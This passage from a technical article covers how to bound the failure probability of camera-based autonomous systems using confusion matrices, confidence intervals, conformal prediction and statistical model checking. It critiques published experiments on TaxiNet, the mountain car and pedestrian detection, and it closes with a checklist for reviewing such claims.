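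The median confidence can stay the same after a dangerous change. If glare blinded the camera in 100 of the 576 tiles, all of them next to a barrier, the median might hardly move. Even the minimum, described in the paper as conservative, is too high for the theorem, which needs the probability that all tiles conform. That probability cannot be higher than the lowest single confidence, and it is usually much lower. A valid lower bound is $1 - \sum_s \gamma_s$, where $1-\gamma_s$ is the conformance confidence of tile $s$. With hundreds of tiles, this bound is useful only if nearly all of them have plenty of new data.

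### The waypoint and the mountain car

In the goal-reaching experiment, an agent starts at the point (0, 0) and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in at most 100 steps, without touching the barriers at $x = 12$ and $y = 12$. Its own position is given, but its estimate of the waypoint's position includes random noise. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles, each 0.5 units wide, and collected 200 estimates in each.

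They report several lower bounds on the probability of success for this tile size:

| Source of the figure | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Main results, start at (0, 0) | at least 0.6909 |
| Main results, start at (7.5, 7.5) | at least 0.8430 |
| Comparison of tile sizes | at least 0.9998 |
| Comparison of environments | at least 0.5837 |
| Simulated runs without a shift | 4,000 of 4,000 successful |

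All the lower bounds are consistent with the simulated runs. But the main results and the comparison of tile sizes both use $\alpha = 0.05$, and 0.9998 is higher than the bound for any of the ten starting points in the main results. The description of the noise may explain the difference. It gives a fixed variance of 0.5 in one place and a variance between 0.5 and 4 for the same training environment in another. A reader cannot tell how tight the method's bounds are without knowing which noise was used for which figure.

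Changing only the tile size raises the lower bound from 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide to 0.067 at 0.8 units, 0.695 at 0.75 and 0.9998 at 0.5. A low bound may therefore mean only that the tiles are too large. This is consistent with another measurement, in which the model contained every simulated trajectory, but on average only about a fifth of the transitions out of a state, real and modelled combined, were in both sets.

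To test the check of new environments, Peper and colleagues added a constant offset to the waypoint's estimated position. Without an offset, the conformance confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four data sets. With offsets between 2.45 and 3.00, it was zero in all ten cases, so any threshold between zero and 0.65 separates the two groups.

However, these shifts are very large. The agent succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the waypoint, so an offset of 2.45 makes it aim outside the target. Success rates in the shifted environments were between 2.5% and 50.5%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below the model's lower bound of 0.5837. A drop in success from 100% to 90% would be a serious problem for a safety claim, and the experiment doesn't show whether the check would detect it.

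They suggest 0.5 as a possible threshold. In the comparison of tile sizes, the conformance confidence was 0.464, 0.450, 0.314 and 0.406, from the largest tiles to the smallest. If that comparison used an unshifted environment, as its description suggests, a threshold of 0.5 would have raised a false alarm at every tile size.

In the mountain-car experiment, the images are noisy, and the controller receives the true speed along with the estimated position. The car must reach a position of 0.45 within 200 steps. The model checker found a success probability of at least 0.9991 from two starting states: position 0.2 with speed 0.07, and position 0.3 with speed 0.06.

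Both starts are close to the goal, and the car is already moving towards it at or near its maximum speed of 0.07. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, the car reaches the goal within four steps from either start, even if the controller pushes it the wrong way at every step. The position estimates therefore cannot affect the outcome, so the bound of 0.9991 is no evidence that the method can verify a system that depends on its camera. A start at the bottom of the valley would test this, because the car has to swing back and forth from there to gain speed.

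Peper and colleagues also ran the conformance check for the mountain car on 50 new episodes, but these had the same image noise as the training data, so the check did not test a change in the images. It showed that a smaller $\alpha$ widens the intervals, which raises the conformance confidence and lowers the guaranteed safety. In their sample pictures, the position error is 0.58 at the strongest noise level shown, which suggests that a test with changed images could produce errors outside the range of −0.5 to 0.5 that the model's error classes cover.

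### Which changes leave the rows valid

A distribution shift does not always require new images. Which parts of the model remain valid depends on what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the starting state, in the motion of the system, in the rewards and in the observations. Rewards play no role in the failure probability of a fixed controller. For a car, the other three have different consequences:

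| What changes | Example | Are the matrix rows still valid? | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | more cars approach at high speed | yes | recompute from the new starting states |
| Motion | worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance | yes | rebuild the transitions |
| Observation | fog, a new camera, unfamiliar vehicles | no | collect new test images |

Some events belong in more than one line. Rain lengthens the stopping distance and also changes the images.

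A new controller leads the vehicle through different states, but the rates remain valid if the rows describe those states correctly. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call this a control-based shift, as distinct from a deployment shift, which changes the rates themselves. The YOLO11 experiment contains a control-based shift because the car drove at constant speed during data collection and braked during the test. The rates carry over if distance is the only thing that affects detection, but they may not if braking tilts the camera downwards.

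A change in how often true states occur can still invalidate a row that mixes different states. In the example with two distances, half of the test images came from 30 metres and the row's miss rate was 0.105. If a new speed limit meant that 80% of the decisive images came from 30 metres, the row's miss rate would rise to 0.162, although the detector's performance at each distance had not changed. With a separate row for each distance, the old rates would still be correct.

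Scarbro and Mangal use the intervals while the system is running. Their shield tracks the probability of each possible system state for every set of rates within the intervals, and blocks an action unless it is likely enough to be safe under all of them. The rates may change from one step to the next as long as they stay within their intervals. The intervals are built with Clopper–Pearson limits and a union bound. TaxiNet is one of the four case studies. The version of the shield with a guarantee works for small models but is too slow for the largest, and a faster version based on sampling has no such guarantee.

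They argue that the intervals also offer some protection against a deployment shift, because they allow the rates to differ from the estimates. This protection is accidental, since the width of a confidence interval depends on the number of test images and not on how much the weather can change. Testing more images under the old conditions would therefore reduce the protection. For an aircraft pointing right, the rate of "heading left" was 211/1972, and its joint 95% interval extends about 0.018 above the estimate. With a hundred times as many images, it would extend only about 0.0017.

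### How far the rates may move

A team can make room for a shift deliberately by adding a margin $\varepsilon$ to both ends of every interval. Let $C_\varepsilon$ be the set of matrices that fit these wider intervals, with every entry between 0 and 1 and every row adding up to 1. The largest margin for which the claim still holds is

$$\varepsilon^* = \max\Big\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \max_{p \in C_\varepsilon} f(p) \le \beta\Big\},$$

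where $f(p)$ is the failure probability and $\beta$ the limit in the safety claim. The worst-case failure probability never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, so a program can find $\varepsilon^*$ by repeatedly halving a search range and running the model checker each time. If the original intervals have joint coverage of $1-\delta$, the claim holds with at least that confidence for any new environment whose rates differ from the old ones by no more than $\varepsilon^*$.

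Take the taxiing aircraft's most likely route to a heading error, whose four rates have upper limits of 0.8563, 0.3179, 0.3596 and 0.1255. The product of these is 0.0123. Suppose the team claims that the probability of this route is at most 0.02. If only the last rate changes, it can rise by 0.079, to 0.204, before the claim fails. If all four can rise together, the margin is 0.035:

$$0.8913 \times 0.3529 \times 0.3946 \times 0.1605 \approx 0.0199.$$

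A new weather condition would probably affect all four rates, so 0.035 is the more realistic margin. It is small compared with the 0.14 drop in PointPillars' detection rate for groups of pedestrians between its best and worst distance ranges, which occurred without any change in the sensor or the detector.

A margin in the rates assumes that the chain is otherwise correct, and this assumption matters most if the new condition lasts. The system that fails after three misses in a row missed 10 of 200 test images. The upper limit for its miss rate is 0.090, which gives a failure probability of 0.00073. If the claimed limit on the failure probability is 0.001, the miss rate can rise to 0.10. The claim then still holds if up to about 1.1% of images are completely unusable, provided they are scattered at random, since $0.989 \times 0.090 + 0.011 \approx 0.10$.

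Fog makes all three images of the same approach unusable. If a share $\varepsilon$ of approaches takes place in such fog, the failure probability is up to

$$(1-\varepsilon) \times 0.00073 + \varepsilon,$$

and the claim already fails when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.00027, or one approach in 3,700. The tolerance is about 40 times smaller than for scattered images, although the share of unusable images has the same effect on the average miss rate. For a condition that lasts, the team should therefore compute the failure probability separately and weight it by how often the condition occurs.

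A modest number of new images can show whether a rate is still within its margin. If TaxiNet reported "heading left" in 11 of 100 independent images of an aircraft pointing right, taken in new weather, the one-sided 95% upper limit for that error rate would be about 0.18. This is below the 0.204 at which the claim fails if the other three rates stay within their old limits, but above the 0.1605 allowed if all four can rise together.

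## Checking the result against whole-system runs and planning the data

New test images can show whether the rates in the matrix still hold. To check whether the chain combines those rates correctly, a team has to run the whole system, with its camera, network and controller, and count the runs that violate the specification.

### Counting failures directly

Statistical model checking estimates a probability by this kind of counting. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the method for executable models. A program simulates random runs, counts those that satisfy the property, and computes a confidence interval from the count. Each run either satisfies the property or doesn't, so the count is binomial and the Clopper–Pearson interval applies, as it does for an entry in the confusion matrix. The number of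 states hardly matters, because the program never has to store them all.

The runs must use the network itself to label images, on the road or in a simulator that renders them, because the network's behavior is in doubt. If the program instead simulates the chain built from the confusion matrix, more runs only bring the estimate closer to the number that a model checker computes from the same chain.

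Direct counting is expensive when failures are rare. Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million, and sees no failures in $n$ runs. The zero-count formula requires $(1-10^{-6})^n \le 0.05$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \approx 2{,}995{,}731,$$

or about 3 million runs.

For the system that fails after three misses in a row, the matrix route needs far less. The failure probability is $p^3$, which is at most one in a million if the miss rate $p$ is at most 0.01. The same formula with 0.01 in place of $10^{-6}$ gives

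$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so 299 images without a miss are enough.

The confusion-matrix method needs about 10,000 times fewer observations. This reduction comes entirely from the model's assumptions, because 299 separate images contain no information about how often three misses occur together. If the detector always misses the same 1% of pedestrians, the failure probability is 0.01, which is 10,000 times the claimed limit.

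Budde and colleagues found that many existing tools for statistical model checking use intervals with too little coverage or need more runs than necessary. The excess runs often come from using the Okamoto bound, which is the same as Hoeffding's inequality for binomial counts. The bound requires 18,445 runs to estimate any probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, while a Clopper–Pearson interval needs about 9,700 even in the worst case. An absolute margin is also a poor target for rare failures, since the Okamoto bound requires 1.8 trillion runs for a margin of one in a million.

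### What a moderate number of runs can test

A few thousand whole-system runs can show that a model is wrong, though they are too few to establish a failure probability of one in a million. For the taxiing aircraft, the 95% interval from the confusion matrix was 0.0067 to 0.0144 for a heading error within two moves. If a team simulates 2,000 such runs with TaxiNet processing every image, and 22 end in a heading error, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the whole system is 0.0069 to 0.0166.

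The two intervals overlap, so the runs give no reason to reject the chain, but they do not confirm it closely. The true probability could be 0.0067 in the chain and 0.0166 in the real system, about two and a half times as high. Two wrong assumptions could also cancel each other out, for example if the images in the matrix are too difficult but the chain ignores persistent errors.

Now suppose that 74 runs end in a heading error, which gives an interval of 0.029 to 0.046. If the chain were correct, both intervals would estimate the same probability. Each would miss it in at most 5% of data sets, so they would fail to overlap in at most 10%, and usually far less often. Because these intervals don't overlap, at least one assumption is probably false.

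The team should expect a count of 74 if the errors persist as strongly as the measured rates allow, because the probability of two right turns is then 0.037. With only 200 runs, the team would expect about 7 heading errors. The interval for 7 out of 200 is 0.014 to 0.071, which overlaps the matrix interval, so a test this small could easily miss even this extreme dependence.

If the chain's result does not match the whole-system runs, recorded labels can narrow down which assumption is false. The team can fill a new confusion matrix with the images from the runs and rebuild the chain. If the new result matches the counted failures, the old rates did not apply to the states and conditions in the runs. If it still does not match, the likely causes are dependence between labels, differences between states that share a row, or a wrong model of the motion.

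Partial sequences of misses occur more often than full failures and can be used to test the same assumption. In the three-miss system with a miss rate of 0.05, independent errors would produce two misses at the start of a run in about 5 of 2,000 runs. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the expected number is 24. The expected number of runs with three misses in a row is 0.25 if errors are independent and about 9 with that correlation.

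Agreement on common failures is weak evidence of agreement on rare ones. Suppose one run in 10,000 takes place in fog so thick that the system always fails. This adds 0.0001 to the failure probability, too little to notice next to a heading-error probability of 0.01. A set of 2,000 runs has an 82% chance of including no such fog. But if the team claims a failure probability of one in a million for some other specification, the fog alone makes the true value 100 times the claimed one.

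Neither of the two main case studies checks its result against whole-system runs. Badithela and colleagues list hardware experiments as future work, and Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to validate their models through hardware simulations.

### Measuring coverage with known rates

Whole runs test the model. A separate simulation can test the statistical method, because in a simulation the team knows the true failure probability. It works as follows:

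1. Choose a set of true rates, such as those estimated for TaxiNet, and compute the true failure probability with a model checker.
2. Draw an artificial confusion matrix from these rates, with the planned number of images in each row.
3. Compute the interval for the failure probability from this matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and count how many intervals contain the true value.

The share of intervals that contain the true value estimates the method's actual coverage. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 percentage points when the coverage is near 95%. For a safety claim, the team should also count the intervals that lie entirely below the true value, since those dangerously understate the failure probability.

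For the three-miss system no random draws are necessary, because the binomial probabilities of all possible counts give the exact answer. With a true miss rate of 0.05 and 200 images, nominal 95% intervals perform like this:

| Method | Coverage | Entirely below the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method on the probability | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Delta method on its logarithm | 94.7% | 0.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson, both ends cubed | 96.7% | 0.9% |

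These figures hold only for a miss rate of 0.05. Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level for every true probability, not just on average. In their example with 50 runs, the textbook 90% normal interval has less than 90% coverage for many true probabilities, while the Clopper–Pearson interval always reaches 90%. A team should therefore repeat the simulation with several sets of rates, including some in which the dangerous error is so rare that it usually does not occur in the test.

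A simulation that draws every label independently cannot reveal problems caused by persistent errors, so the team has to include the persistence in the simulation. Suppose the miss rate varies between pedestrians according to the earlier Beta distribution, with an average of 0.05, and the test set contains one image each of 200 different pedestrians. The number of misses and the intervals have the same distributions as before, but the true probability of three misses in a row is now 0.0044. The Clopper–Pearson interval reaches this value only if the test set contains at least 23 misses, which happens in about one test set in 5,000. Its coverage therefore falls from 96.7% to 0.02%, and the team cannot detect this from the test data.

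### Conformal methods

Some methods treat a whole run as one observation, so they need no assumption about how the errors within it depend on one another. One group of them uses conformal prediction, which sets a limit for a new error from the ranking of earlier ones. Let $Z_1, \ldots, Z_N$ be the error sizes in a calibration set and $Z_{N+1}$ a new one. If the $N+1$ values are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, the new value is equally likely to take any rank. Therefore

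$$\Pr\big(Z_{N+1} \le Z_{(k)}\big) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $Z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration value. With 1,500 values and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is the 1,426th smallest.

The regional method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (December 2025) scores a trajectory by the network's largest error while the system is in a given region. It uses these scores to set an error limit for each region. A program called Verisig then computes every state the system could reach if the network's errors stayed within those limits. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, a new run stays inside these reachable sets throughout. Errors may persist for any length of time within a run, but the trajectories must be independent and come from the controller under test. A new controller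 therefore requires new trajectories, though a confusion matrix may remain usable.

The authors tested the method on a mountain car with a camera and on a small racing car with lidar. For each, they simulated 4,000 trajectories, half for calibration and half for testing, and set $\alpha$ to 0.05. The table compares their smallest reachable sets with the smallest from an earlier method that assigns error limits to time steps instead of regions:

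| | Mountain car, by region | Mountain car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error limits | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

Using the regions clearly improved the result for the mountain car, though it took five times the computing time, but it made little difference to the total for the racing car. The mountain car's images had a kind of blur that the network had not seen in training. The calibration images had the same blur, so the experiment does not show that the guarantee holds under conditions that first appear after calibration.

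For the racing car, the reachable sets stay about 21 centimetres from the walls, so the probability of a collision is at most 5%. This is a weak bound for 4,000 trajectories, because if none of them hit a wall, counting alone would bound the probability at 0.075% with 95% confidence. The reachability analysis adds a guaranteed distance from the walls and shows that it is smallest just after the corner. A bound of one in a million would require at least 999,999 calibration trajectories even with a single region, because with fewer, the rank $k$ exceeds $N$ and the limit is infinite.

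The 5% is also an average over both calibration sets and new runs, which makes it different from a confidence level. For one region with 1,500 scores, the share of new runs within the limit varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, and it is below 95% for nearly half of the sets. A claim in the form used so far, with a failure probability $\beta$ and a separate error level $\delta$, needs a higher rank than $k$.

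*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, June 2025) uses conformal prediction for labels. The network returns a set of states instead of a single one, and the set contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A shield allows an action only if it is safe enough for every state in the set. If no action qualifies, the system needs a fallback, such as stopping.

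The guarantee for the sets concerns one new image from the same distribution as the calibration images. Even if it held at every step, a level of 99.5% would allow the true state to be missing at least once in up to 15% of runs with 30 images. Their theorem about whole runs assumes perfect perception. It says that if every allowed action has a risk of at most $\lambda$ and the system never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n'$ steps is at most

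$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n'}.$$

This bound is 0.96 for 30 steps and $\lambda = 0.1$, the smallest value in their experiments. Scarbro and colleagues leave guarantees for runs with imperfect perception to future work.

Their evaluation therefore uses a confusion matrix again. They took 5,500 images with a simulated robot on a taxiway and used 15% of them, or 825, to count how often the network returned each set of states. PRISM then computed the probability of failure from these rates. With 15 true states, each row of the matrix has about 55 images on average, spread over many possible sets. The shield generally made failures less likely than an ordinary shield that relies on the network's single estimate, partly because the system often got stuck first, especially at the 99% and 99.5% levels. These results are point estimates, so all the questions about counting error apply to them.

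Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use networks to predict from the latest camera images the probability that a robot will stay safe over the next steps, then calibrate this prediction with a conformal step. Their method needs neither a confusion matrix nor a model of the robot's motion. The calibrated prediction can serve as a warning during a run, but it does not bound the failure probability over all runs.

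### How many images, and in which rows

Planning starts from the target and works backwards. For a limit of one in a million, the three-miss system needs a miss rate of at most 0.01. The requirement of 299 images without a miss is the smallest possible test, but a good detector can easily fail it. The table shows larger tests with the same 95% confidence, and how likely a detector with a true miss rate of 0.005 is to pass them:

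| Misses allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

The team has to choose one line before the test. Suppose it starts with 299 images, extends the test to 473 after one miss, and to 628 after a second. Each test alone has an error level of 5%, but a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.01 has a 9% probability of passing one of them. Budde and colleagues warn against the related practice of checking the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough, which is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson intervals. A valid alternative is to use part of $\delta$ for a rough first interval and calculate the remaining sample size from that interval.

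When the failure probability depends on several rows, the ranking of the entries shows where more images help most. The delta method gives the variance of the logarithm of the estimated failure probability as

$$\sum_i \frac{V_i}{n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of images in row $i$ and $V_i$ is the variance that a single image from that row would contribute. For a product of rates from different rows, $V_i = (1-p_i)/p_i$. If all images cost the same, the smallest total that achieves a variance $v$ is

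$$n_i = \frac{\sqrt{V_i}\,\sum_j \sqrt{V_j}}{v}.$$

With these sizes, one more image reduces the variance by the same amount in every row, so moving images between rows gains nothing.

For the taxiing aircraft's most likely route to a heading error, the total variance was 0.00519 and the 95% interval had a relative half-width of about 15%. The 1,972 images of an aircraft pointing right (heading state 2 in the published model) contributed 0.00423 of that variance. If the team doubles the images in this row and the rates stay the same, the row's share falls to 0.00212 and the total to 0.00308. The ratio of the interval's upper end to the estimate becomes

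$$e^{1.96\sqrt{0.00308}} \approx 1.115,$$

a half-width of about 11.5%. Doubling the row for a straight aircraft would take 7,035 new images, over three times as many, and would only lower the half-width from 15.2% to 14.9%.

To reduce the half-width to 10%, the row for an aircraft pointing right needs about 5,950 images, three times as many as it has now. Adding images to this row alone cannot bring the half-width below about 6%, because the other three rates have errors too. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise suggest using the confusion matrices to decide where to add data, but do not give numbers.

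It may be better to use the images to remove the assumption that position and heading errors are independent. The team could measure how often TaxiNet reports "centre" and "heading left" together, once for a centred, straight aircraft and once for one on the right and pointing right. If the joint rates are near the products of the separate rates, 0.256 and 0.036, the formula gives about 2,300 images for the first state and 7,000 for the second. These 9,300 images would give the same 15% half-width as the existing 11,108, without assuming independence.

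Errors that have not occurred in the data need a separate calculation. To show that such an error has a rate of at most $p$, the zero-count bound requires about $\ln(m/\delta)/p$ images if $m$ entries share the error level $\delta$. For TaxiNet's 34 entries and $\delta = 0.05$, this is $6.5/p$, compared with $3/p$ for a single entry.

These sample sizes are based on approximations and on rates from earlier data. Before collecting data, the team can run the coverage simulation with the planned row totals and count how often the upper limit falls below the target. If this happens in only half of the simulated tests, the planned sample is too small.

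Published confusion matrices often have far fewer samples per row than such plans require. In the 2022 version of the YOLOv3 experiment by Badithela and colleagues, 31 of 158 nearby pedestrians were detected, which gives a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.27 for the detection rate, even if all 158 are independent. A relative half-width of 10% would require about 1,700 independent pedestrians.

### A checklist for published failure probabilities

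1. Does the printed formula forbid exactly the runs that count as failures?
2. Do the entry rates divide each count by the total for its true state?
3. Are the row totals printed, so that a reader can recompute the intervals?
4. Is the stated probability a point estimate or an upper limit with a confidence level?
5. Do the intervals jointly cover every row and entry that the model uses?
6. Does every label with a count of zero have an upper limit above zero?
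7. Are the test images independent, or do many show the same object or drive?
8. Does the model allow for errors that persist from one image to the next?
9. Do states with clearly different error rates share a row?
10. Did the team fix the classifier, its thresholds and the sample size before the final test?
11. Do the test images come from the conditions in which the system will operate?
12. How many whole runs support the model, and were the failures in them as rare as the claim?
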